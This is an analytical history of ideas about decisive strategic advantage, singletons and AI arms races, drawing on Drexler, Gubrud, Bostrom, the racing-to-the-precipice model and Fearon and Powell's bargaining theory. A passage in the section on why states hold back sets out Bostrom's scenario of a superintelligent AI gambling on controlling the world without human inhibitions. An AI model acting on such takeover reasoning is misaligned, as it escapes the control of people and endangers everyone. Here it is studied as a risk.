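Drexler wanted the leader to use its lead to develop defences. A dangerous self-copying machine is much simpler to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so the weapons would be possible before the defences. The leader could gain time by giving everyone limited assemblers that made houses and computers but no weapons, and by destroying the records of how it had built the first assemblers. Others would still learn to build unrestricted assemblers eventually. Only totalitarian policing of the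 whole world could prevent that, and Drexler thought such policing about as dangerous as the threat itself. His long-term solution was "active shields", automated defences that would attack hostile machines much as white blood cells attack bacteria.

### Why he gave up on a balance of power

Drexler considered several other strategies before settling on this one. A worldwide ban would be hard to define, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, just as ordinary computing leads to AI. It would also be nearly impossible to verify. The Acheson–Lilienthal report assumed that inspectors could find a uranium plant, but nobody could be sure of finding a microscopic machine or a piece of software.

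Drexler argued that if the democracies alone gave up the research, a more repressive state would take the lead. He thought this would be far worse than giving up nuclear weapons, which can destroy a country but cannot directly rule its people. A state with assemblers or advanced AI could do both, even against determined resistance. He concluded that the democracies must not let an oppressive state develop these technologies first.

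Conquering the world to stop the research would mean occupying hostile countries that had nuclear weapons, and then trusting the conqueror to watch everywhere forever. A secret crash programme would be discovered, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. Drexler also considered a balance of power, which he credited with keeping a measure of peace for four decades. In the past a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but now "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Even if the two sides shared every discovery, they would be like two gunmen with weapons drawn, each able to remove the threat by shooting first. This resembles Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar.

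Drexler proposed that the democracies keep a lead in nanotechnology large enough that they would not panic and cut corners. Open institutions with checks and balances would manage the technology and might offer the Soviets a part in the work. The democracies would also avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory.

That last promise is hard to reconcile with stopping opponents from catching up. If Soviet scientists were about to build assemblers in Siberia, the leader would have to interfere there or accept a rival. Moscow would also have to believe that a country able to overpower it would never do so, the same commitment problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Drexler hoped that institutions with "great built-in inertia" would give opponents some confidence, but a government whose survival depended on those institutions would probably want stronger assurance.

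He admitted that he was simplifying when he wrote as if "we" could make policy for the leading force. He said that nobody fully controls a state, and he described governments as a kind of artificial intelligence, "gross, sluggish, and befuddled" but with superhuman abilities. This description is much closer to Allison's view of a government as a loose collection of organisations than to the view of it as a single rational actor. Yet his plan requires the democracies to act as one and to stay both strong and restrained until the shields are built.

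### Gubrud's case against relying on a lead

The Soviet Union dissolved five years after Drexler's book came out. American military planners now hoped that better technology would keep their country dominant, as it had seemed to do against Iraq in 1991. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, attacked this belief in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He wrote the paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had co-founded.

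Gubrud complained that people who imagine future wars tend to give themselves superweapons and the enemy none, as in the 1980s cartoons where Soviet missiles rose gracefully into the path of American interceptors. He thought the United States led its nearest rivals in industrial technology by a few years at most, and that these rivals let it pull ahead in weapons mainly because keeping up was expensive and they saw little need. He expected nanotechnology to remove both reasons, since automated factories would make weapons cheap and no country would want an army that was useless against its neighbour's.

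Gubrud was also one of the first people to use the term "artificial general intelligence". He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. They would not need to be conscious. Gubrud argued that human limits had slowed the Cold War arms race, because engineers need rest even when they are afraid, and some people resist being sent to war. AI could remove those limits and create much the same dangers as assemblers, even if assemblers never worked.

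A government that developed nanotechnology first would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented competitors from rising. If it did not, it would soon face equally armed rivals. Russell had seen the same choice in 1945. But Gubrud doubted that any country would get so far ahead. A crash programme costs much more the earlier it has to succeed, so countries that could not afford one might finish only a little later. Nuclear weapons would keep deterring attack until nanotechnology was very refined, and democratic leaders would probably be unwilling to start even a non-nuclear war against a large country that had not provoked them.

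The point about cost is weaker than it looks. *Nanotechnology and International Security* also estimates that an assembler might copy itself in fifteen minutes and that a full military build-up might take as little as a day. At that speed, a rival that finished six months later would be far behind. Its protection would come from its nuclear weapons and the leader's reluctance to attack, which are the other half of Gubrud's argument. Such reluctance helped restrain the United States before 1949, but a government that expected to win in a week with few casualties might overcome it more easily.

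### Why equal powers would not be safe either

If several countries got nanotechnology at about the same time, Gubrud expected them to be in more danger than the superpowers had been. He used two tests from Cold War strategic theory. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead brings a real advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first does. Because the machines double with each generation, the arms race is unstable, as a country loses roughly half its relative strength for each generation it falls behind.

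Gubrud thought nanotechnology would also make crises unstable. Swarms of tiny sensors would find the missile submarines that had discouraged a first strike during the Cold War. The two sides' machines would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, and the closer they were, the more a surprise attack could destroy before the victim's forces received an order to respond. Insect-sized devices might also disable nuclear weapons in their silos. He saw that a country lagging in nanotechnology could respond by building more warheads, but he did not think this would be a safe balance either. The world had made about 125,000 warheads since 1945, and with nanotechnology the arsenals could run into the millions.

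If Gubrud was right, nuclear deterrence could keep great powers at peace, as Waltz hoped, only for a limited time. Yet the two men reasoned alike. Gubrud wrote that even without ill will, the fact that sovereign states keep separate armed forces within reach of each other "contains the germ" of an arms race and a war. Waltz would have recognised this as a description of anarchy, but he expected states to go on living with it, whereas Gubrud thought they would have to end it in military matters.

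Gubrud's solution was "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime". States would let one another monitor their territory and would give up the ability to build weapons in huge quantities, beginning with a ban on weapons in orbit. He did not want a world government, because it could become a tyranny, and would have let each country make its own local laws. Such a regime might qualify as a singleton if it could stop any member from rearming, but Gubrud warned that arms control agreements would tend to collapse if members kept threatening each other.

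### Bostrom's generalisation

Bostrom was in contact with this circle before he published on the singleton. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a post on the Foresight Institute's website, he explained that the paper had grown out of a talk at a Foresight gathering and suggested that it might become a Foresight white paper. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) discussed nanotechnology and machine intelligence together, as Drexler and Gubrud had. His singleton note, dated 2005, was a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. Drexler was later a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, and the note carries that institute's name under Bostrom's.

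Bostrom generalized the idea of a power that nobody can challenge. Drexler's leading force was a government with a particular technology, whereas Bostrom's singleton could arise in many ways. A human mind uploaded to a computer might become superintelligent and take over the world. Or all advanced cultures might come to hold the same values, in which case Bostrom would count the values and everyone who held them as a single agency. This is a very loose use of "agency", since people with identical values can still disagree about facts and get in each other's way.

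He thought a good singleton could solve four problems that many independent powers might not.

- It could prevent arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war.
- It could prevent a race to colonise space. Robin Hanson, an economist, had built a model in which competing colonists burn up the resources that everyone might have shared.
- It could prevent extreme inequality, such as a single state or individual gaining a decisive technology and using it to seize enormous wealth or harm everyone else.
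- It could steer evolution away from terrible outcomes by changing which traits help people to survive and multiply, since nothing guarantees that competition will favour good ones.

The third problem complicates the proposal because a state that seized such an advantage might itself become a singleton. Bostrom answered that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. His argument therefore supports creating a singleton early and by agreement, not racing to become one.

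The greatest danger was that the singleton might be bad. When one country ruins its economy today, others can overtake it or invade it, some of its people can leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. None of this would help inside a bad singleton. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce this risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, though only while those in charge allowed it.

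### Why he expected one

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One reason was a historical trend he took from Robert Wright's *Nonzero*, in which people moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and then international organisations. But the record since 1945 is mixed. International bodies have multiplied, but so have sovereign states, as empires broke up, and the United Nations grew from 51 members to 192 by 2006. Earlier states also often merged or expanded to compete with their neighbours, a motive that would be missing from the final step to a singleton because a united world would have no outside rivals.

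Fear of a common disaster might replace competition. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars, and he thought another catastrophe might build support for a singleton. Better surveillance and lie detection could make a singleton easier to run, while cryptography could make central control harder.

Bostrom's other main reason was a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology. He wrote that a leader could "prevent other agencies from catching up" and cited Drexler, who had written that the leading force would probably ensure that "no opponents are allowed to catch up". The citation and the similar wording make this the best-documented link between the two writers. Bostrom did not discuss Gubrud's reasons for doubting that anyone would get such a lead, although he cited the same paper when discussing arms races.

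The technology was still hypothetical. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) reported that a National Research Council committee had reviewed his technical work and found that the performance of such systems could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence". He had also concluded that tiny self-copying machines were unnecessary, because a desktop factory would be simpler. Much of the strategic argument would still hold if these factories could make more factories. He thought a 10-kilogram factory could make its own weight in products within hours. If those products could include another factory, and each doubling took four hours, 27 doublings would turn 10 kilograms into more than a million tonnes in under five days.

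### What the reference list can show

Bostrom cites each of the five works in his reference list for a particular claim. The table pairs each of those claims, and one he gave no source for, with the closest idea in neorealism.

| Claim in Bostrom's note | Work cited | Nearest neorealist idea |
|---|---|---|
| Independent powers risk ruinous arms races | Gubrud | States under anarchy must arm themselves |
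| Competing colonists would burn up the resources of space | Hanson | None close |
| Evolution could lead to terrible outcomes | Bostrom's own earlier paper | None close |
| Political units have grown larger | Wright | States rarely die |
| A breakthrough could give one agency a decisive lead | Drexler | Other states balance against a leader |
| Other states overtake a failing state or inspire its reform | None | Competition and socialisation |

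The last row is the closest match. Bostrom worried that a singleton would lack the corrective that Waltz saw in competition between states. But economists make the same argument about companies, so the resemblance does not show that Bostrom got the idea from Waltz.

The row on a decisive lead, by contrast, is modest evidence against a strong neorealist influence. A neorealist would first object that other states would balance against a would-be singleton. Bostrom mentioned that creating one by force could be dangerous if opponents were powerful, but he did not ask whether they would combine, or do so in time. Someone working from Waltz would probably have spent longer on this. The 2002 remarks or Bostrom's notes from the period might still show more influence.

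Cold War thinking did reach Bostrom's sources, through deterrence theory rather than the debate about how many great powers are safest. Gubrud named Cold War "strategic stability theory" as the origin of his two tests and wrote at length about the Cuban missile crisis and the "balance of terror". The works he cited in the body of his paper were mostly about technology and American defence policy, and none was by a neorealist. When Bostrom cited Gubrud on arms races, he therefore drew indirectly on the deterrence theory that Wohlstetter and Schelling had helped to develop.

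## 2010–2014: AI races and the first project to pull ahead

In his 2005 note on the singleton, Bostrom said little about how one AI project could get far enough ahead to create one. Over the next few years, he and the researchers Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong worked on that question and on how a race for the lead would affect safety.

### How months could become generations

Some people had argued that regulating AI would fail, as attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed how the two cases differ. Shulman and Armstrong then developed the comparison in a summary of a planned paper.

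They did not expect drones and similar weapons to upset the balance between the leading military powers, because a state that lagged slightly in drones could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They were more worried about an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems design better AI systems. A government might launch an "AI Manhattan Project", get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to speed up the rest of its research. A rival only months behind could then be many generations behind in technology.

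Suppose AI makes research a hundred times faster. In six months the leader would make fifty years of progress at the old rate. A rival that started six months late would be roughly like an army with the weapons of 1941 facing the Gulf War coalition of 1991. Shulman and Armstrong thought a state was much more likely to be able to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely with a gap like this than with a lead of one generation.

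To show that such leads are plausible, they pointed to the first five nuclear powers, which tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The shortest gap was three years, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. But only the gap between 1945 and 1949 shows how far the leader was ahead of its nearest rival, and the Soviet Union was fighting a German invasion for most of the Manhattan Project. Two governments that both recognized the value of a technology in advance might finish much closer together.

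Shulman and Armstrong also argued that the leader could keep its monopoly with far fewer resources and deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its own after 1945. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who concludes from the American case that a monopoly is hard to use, but it assumes that faster research quickly produces usable weapons, when even an AI that designs a new missile in a day still needs a factory to build it.

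They thought states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Because of nuclear deterrence, other states can usually tolerate one more nuclear power, whereas one state's intelligence explosion could expose everyone to an accident or domination. But an agreement on AI would be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country, and a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might soon be strong enough to ignore any punishment.

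The history of nuclear weapons offered little evidence about how leaders would treat the risk of an accident. Manhattan Project scientists had considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a serious risk to humanity in order to get a decisive weapon. Somebody in an AI race might have to make that decision, and the winner would get most of the benefit of finishing first while everyone shared the risk.

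### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

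A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If they choose the same safety level, each has an even chance of winning. If one team now lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.01*s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which costs it 0.005. Cutting the corner pays when

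0.01*s* > 0.005, that is, when *s* > 0.5.

Both teams therefore keep lowering their precautions until *s* is 0.5, and the first AI has an even chance of causing a disaster. Each team's expected result is 0.25. If both had taken full precautions, each team's expected result would have been 0.5, but either could have gained by lowering its own.

The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to other cases, with *µ* still at 1. The last three columns give the probability of disaster.

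| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. It also becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay in front. Cold War arms control, by contrast, had assumed that inspection would calm both sides. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy could also hinder an agreement to slow down, because it would make it harder for teams to trust one another.

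Adding teams makes the race safer when skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions without losing its lead. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five.

Waltz also preferred two competitors to five, but for unrelated reasons. He worried about war between great powers, whereas the danger in this model is an accident that no team wants. *Racing to the Precipice* uses the phrase "arms race" but cites no work on the Cold War or international relations. Its seven references are about AI, the risks of AI and the harm that true information can do.

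Each team in the model is a single player with one capability and one safety level, *s*. Nobody in a real laboratory sets *s* directly, because it depends on testing procedures, deadlines and who has authority to stop a release, much as the risk from a nuclear force depends on what its crews have practised. The model can explain why a team might want to cut corners, but not why a team that wanted to be careful might fail.

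International relations scholars already called a similar trap the security dilemma: one state arms for its own defence, others feel threatened and arm in response, and all end up less safe. *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (McIntosh, 2010) had applied the concept to AI and other emerging technologies, citing the political scientists John Herz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser. McIntosh, also a political scientist, expected firms and "super-empowered individuals" to compete as well as states. He complained that people who wanted to enhance humanity with technology worried about human error and machines out of control, but rarely about the political pressures that would drive rational people to adopt dangerous technologies. His article appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had published Bostrom's paper on existential risks, so the concept was available when the racing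 model was developed, although the paper presenting that model does not cite it.

Some readers quickly applied the model to governments. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, thought states would probably take over AI development and considered a race between the United States and China a reasonable possibility. He looked to Cold War arms control for remedies, but Ted Greenwood's 1986 study of it had found no agreement that stopped the United States from pursuing a new technology it both wanted and was able to develop. Tomasik also worried that talking about a race might start one. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They mostly agreed that the dangers of AI would not lead the United States to block it, since a foreign power might then build it first.

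### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked when a project's lead would become a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depended mainly on the speed of the "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the next one began. If it took decades, several projects would go through it together and none would get far enough ahead to gain such an advantage. A takeoff of some months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

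To estimate the likely size of a lead, he compared when the United States and the Soviet Union first had each of six technologies. The slower country trailed by about 49 months on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union was ahead in satellites and human spaceflight, and none of these leads decided the Cold War. To be decisive, a lead in AI would have to be of a different kind, one that grows by itself.

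Bostrom explained how the first project could pull ahead. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later is still three months short of its own crossover when the leader reaches superintelligence.

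One of his equations shows how suddenly the gap might open. Let *x* be a system's capability as a multiple of its level at the crossover. Before that point, people do the work and *x* doubles every 18 months. Afterwards its growth is proportional to *x*(1 + *x*). The 1 stands for the people's effort and the *x* beside it for the system's own, while the other *x* reflects an assumption that each improvement makes the next one easier. After *t* months,

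*x* = 1 / (2^(1 − *t*/18) − 1).

If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the equation gives these results.

| Months after leader's crossover | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 times |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 8 times |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 260 times |

The race looks close for a year and is then decided within weeks. Bostrom offered the equation only as an illustration, and it must break down by 18 months, when it makes capability infinite. The result depends heavily on improvements getting easier. If they stayed equally hard, a self-improving system's capability would grow exponentially, and a rival six months behind would always trail by the same factor.

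The rival might also copy the leader. Bostrom accepted that imitation usually helps laggards, but he thought a project far enough behind might not understand what it was copying. The leader could try to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. If the leader were an AI, it would have no disgruntled employees who might sell its secrets.

Nick Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, if they noticed it in time. Rival states could avoid a race by working together, but he thought this would require great trust. Such trust was lacking at the 1986 Reykjavík summit, where President Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

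### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, the economist whose model of space colonisation Bostrom had used, doubted that a single project would pull ahead. In 2008 he debated the question on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought one self-improving machine might quickly overtake the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013), where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange as a book with guest posts by Shulman and James Miller.

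Hanson accepted the idea of extremely fast growth. By his estimates, which Bostrom reports, the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks. But a project with 0.01 per cent of such an economy would keep the same share if it grew only as fast as everyone else. Even if it doubled every week while the rest of the world doubled every two weeks, it would need about six months to match everyone else combined.

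To show why he thought this unlikely, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon outgrow the world economy. Investors would be right to doubt it, because companies normally improve by drawing on tools and ideas from thousands of others. He expected AI to develop the same way. A capable system would need vast knowledge and many small innovations, and projects that traded these would do better than one that tried to make everything itself.

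Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that a project with a $1 billion budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became a thousand times more productive. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could give a project a decisive advantage, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

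Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that one project will outgrow the whole economy, but weaker against a project that only needs to win a fight. Being able to find every missile submarine or shut down an enemy's communications might be enough for that. The objection also depends on trade and copying, which a government that had nationalised the leading project would try to prevent. Shulman and Armstrong had already said that the balance between a project's own growth and the spread of its technology was one of the main things to work out.

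### Why a state might hold back and an AI might not

A project with a decisive advantage could still choose not to use it. Bostrom's example was the American atomic monopoly, and he thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. His discussion names Russell, von Neumann and the Baruch Plan, but no neorealist, so it documents the influence of the history of 1945–1949 but not of polarity theory. Bostrom also wrote in his acknowledgements that the influences on the book were too many to document fully, so the lack of neorealist names is only weak evidence that neorealism did not influence him.

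He gave several reasons why people might hold back. States usually value what they have more than what they might gain, and few would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. Leaders may have moral rules against conquest or be unsure how it would turn out. Conquest could also cause terrible losses, as a nuclear war would have even during the monopoly.

Another reason is that the people who seize power must worry about each other. Suppose a group of a hundred could take over the world. Sixty of them could then exclude the rest, thirty-five of those sixty could do the same, and then twenty of the thirty-five. Since nobody can be sure of ending up in the last group, many may prefer to keep the existing rules. KatjaGrace observed that the United States as a whole might have dominated the world with its monopoly, but a small group of Americans could hardly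 have done so.

Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might have none of these inhibitions. It might value each additional gain as much as the last, and so gamble on a small chance of controlling the world. It would understand its situation better, and if it were a single unified agent, it would have no fellow conspirators to fear. A first strike would also be far more tempting if technology let a state disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

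In this argument Bostrom treats human organisations much as Allison did, as groups of people with different interests, and treats only AI as a single actor. But an AI system might consist of thousands of copies with different tasks and instructions, and whether they would act as one agent is an open question. Bostrom also omits an intermediate case, in which a few officials could command a powerful AI. They would still have to fear one another, but they would need the cooperation of far fewer people than any earlier government did.

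### What "multipolar" meant in the book

Bostrom uses "multipolar outcome" to mean a world with several competing superintelligent agencies after the takeoff. He studied it mainly with economics, game theory and evolutionary theory, and used political science only where its findings did not depend too much on the particulars of human history. He started from a model associated with Hanson, in which cheap digital workers arrive fairly quickly in a market with secure property rights and little regulation.

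If such machines can do almost any job, human wages fall towards the cost of running a machine, which could be well below what a person needs to live. Bostrom compared this with American horses, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people own capital, which has long earned about 30 per cent of world income and would then earn nearly all of it. Even a small investment could become a fortune, but someone with no savings would depend on charity or the state.

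This prosperity might not last either. Software can copy itself in minutes, so the number of digital minds could grow until most of them earned only enough to pay for the hardware they ran on. Bostrom also considered whether competing agencies might later merge into a singleton, for instance by treaty or after another technological breakthrough. A multipolar world in his sense could therefore be a stage on the way to a singleton. It could also have millions of competitors without any of them being a great power.

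## 2018–2022: what international relations scholars brought to AI governance

*Superintelligence* relied mainly on economics and game theory, but within four years of its publication political scientists had begun to work on the same problems. Allan Dafoe, who taught political science at Yale, led the Centre for the Governance of AI, a new group at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He told 80,000 Hours that the group had almost a dozen people (*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) still described the field as in its infancy. The political scientists brought theories of why states fight and how they cooperate, but little of the older argument about how many great powers are safest.

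### A reading list for newcomers

In May 2018 Remco Zwetsloot ran a two-week research bootcamp at Yale on arms races and arms control. Two months later he turned its readings into a syllabus, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Zwetsloot, 2018), for people new to AI, international relations or both. The opening list includes chapters 5, 11 and 14 of *Superintelligence*, on decisive strategic advantage, multipolar outcomes and strategy. Much of the theory in the rest of the syllabus comes from Schelling and the later political scientists Robert Jervis, Charles Glaser, James Fearon and Robert Powell.

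| Scholar | Works listed | A central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling | 1960, 1962 (with Morton Halperin), 1966, 1985 | Enemies bargain through threats, and can share an interest in arms control |
| Jervis | 1976, 1978, 2002 | A threat that deters an aggressor may provoke a state that is merely frightened |
| Glaser | 1998 (with Chaim Kaufmann), 2000, 2010 | Whether a state should arm or hold back depends on its power, its technology and what it knows of its rival's motives |
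| Fearon | 1998, 2011 (two), 2018 | War needs an explanation, because a bargain would cost less |
| Powell | 2002, 2006 | Bargains fail when power is about to shift |

The main polarity theorists Waltz, Kaplan, Deutsch, Singer, Mearsheimer and Wohlforth are not on the list. Monteiro appears twice, but for work with Alexandre Debs on shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons, not for his study of unipolarity.

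Zwetsloot's list included some neorealism, since Glaser's 2010 book builds on it and both Glaser and Fearon start from anarchy. A student could therefore learn about anarchy without meeting the argument over whether two powers are safer than five. Zwetsloot also sent anyone who wanted a broader introduction to graduate courses in international relations, where they would almost certainly have read Waltz. His list is therefore better evidence of what he thought useful for AI than of what his students knew.

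Zwetsloot acknowledged that domestic politics, economic competition and long-term international governance were "somewhat absent", and that the readings leaned heavily towards the West. He included four readings on the American politics of arms control and others on the influence of scientists, but not Allison's work on the Cuban missile crisis. The students therefore got much more theory about bargaining between governments than about how a government reaches a decision or carries it out.

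### Why rational states fight

Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100 units. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would do 20 units of damage to each side. On average, A would end up with 40 units and B with 20. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 would leave both better off than fighting, so they ought to be able to find one.

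One of Fearon's explanations for war was that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate them. Another was the commitment problem, which had already divided Washington and Moscow over the Baruch Plan. It can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything. Powell's 2006 article, *War as a Commitment Problem*, made large, rapid shifts in power central to this second explanation.

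A simplified example with two periods shows how such a shift can cause a war that neither side wants. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war now would keep it for both. Let *p*₁ be the declining state's chance of winning now, *p*₂ its chance later and *c* its cost of war. If it fights now, it can expect 2*p*₁ − *c*. If it waits, the most its rival can offer now is the whole prize, worth 1. Later the rival will concede only about as much as the declining state could win by fighting, which is *p*₂ if the costs of a later war are ignored. The declining state therefore prefers war now if

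2*p*₁ − *c* > 1 + *p*₂.

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *c* | War now | Waiting, at best | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Wait |

In the first case, if war also costs the rising state 0.2, it can expect to gain nothing from fighting, because its 10 per cent chance of a prize worth 2 only covers the cost. It would gladly promise the declining state 0.9 in each period and keep 0.1 for itself. The declining state would get 1.8 in total, which is also better for it than war. But in the second period the rising state could demand 0.7, and nobody could hold it to its promise.

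The same condition can be written as

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > (1 − *p*₁) + *c*.

The left side is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, and the right side is the extra share it could get by bargaining now plus the cost of war. When *p*₁ is 0.9, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.3. If *p*₁ is 0.6 instead, the left side drops to 0.3 and the right side rises to 0.6.

The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Suppose each period is a year, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.1 every three months, from 0.9 at the start to 0.2 in the last quarter. War at the start is still worth 1.6. But if the state waits three months, it can get up to 0.25 in that time and then about 0.8 of the remaining 1.75, a total of 1.65. Waiting is also better in every later quarter. The state ends up weaker than in the first case of the table, but it never has a reason to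 attack, because its rival can compensate it for each small loss of power as it happens.

How long the new balance lasts can matter even more. In the second case the state waited, but if its chance of winning stays at 0.3 for three more periods instead of one, war is worth 4 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.2 and waiting at most 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so it fights. The more permanent the winner's advantage looks, the stronger the reason to fight before anyone has it. A singleton is an extreme case, because Bostrom thought it might last forever.

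A higher cost of war makes war less likely. In the two-period version, if the cost *c* is 1 or more, no shift in power is large enough to make war worthwhile. A nuclear war would destroy far more than most disputes are worth, so there is good reason to doubt that nuclear-armed states would fight over an ordinary change in power. That reason is weaker if a government expects to lose its independence for good, or believes it can stop its rival without a nuclear war.

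### What changes when nobody counts poles

The number of great powers does not appear in this inequality. A world of two powers can be very dangerous if one is about to overtake the other, while a world of five may be fairly calm if their relative strength hardly changes. Waltz had asked which arrangement of power was safer, but Fearon and Powell drew attention to how fast the arrangement was changing.

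The number of powers can still affect the result indirectly. Suppose a third power promises to protect the declining state in the first case, raising that state's later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.65. Waiting is then worth up to 1.65, slightly more than war. A bipolar world has no third power large enough to make that promise. But more powers also mean more pairs in which a sudden shift could start a war, so the model gives no general reason to prefer few powers or many.

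A rising state may also choose not to arm. Debs and Monteiro argued in 2014 that the threat of attack will usually deter a state from starting a weapons programme that would cause a large shift in power, if everyone can see the programme. Preventive wars are then more likely when a programme is hard to see, and the attacker may be wrong about it, as the United States was about Iraq in 2003. This is worrying for AI, because a large data centre is easy to find but its owner can hide what it is training there.

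Even a visible programme may not lead to war. In one case on Zwetsloot's list, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A few Chinese bombs would still have left the United States far stronger than China, so *p*₂ was high. A preventive war over AI would make sense only if a government expected to lose much more of its relative power.

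### Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) listed four sources of catastrophic risk: lasting totalitarian rule, preventive war by a great power, AI with the wrong goals, and competition so intense that everyone has to give up what they value to keep up. He wrote that first-strike advantages, shifts in power or new means of destruction might tempt a great power into preventive war. Zwetsloot had called a preventive strike over AI "probably a distant" risk.

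Dafoe asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. The 2013 racing model suggests that it is, because a close rival pressures the leader to cut corners, which makes an accident more likely. If so, Dafoe wrote, leading developers might do well to stop their capabilities from spreading. But a growing lead could also make war more likely because of the commitment problem, since a rival that expects the lead to become domination has more reason to attack while it still can. Anyone who wants to preserve a large lead for the sake of safety therefore also has to explain how to reassure rivals.

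According to Dafoe, countries are more likely to reach an agreement if everyone can quickly see who is breaking it, if cheating would take a long time to bring any advantage, and if power is unlikely to shift between them. He thought AI met these conditions poorly. Cooperation might still be possible because governments could come to share a fear of disaster, and because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. Those relations had worsened by October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to limit China's military use of AI.

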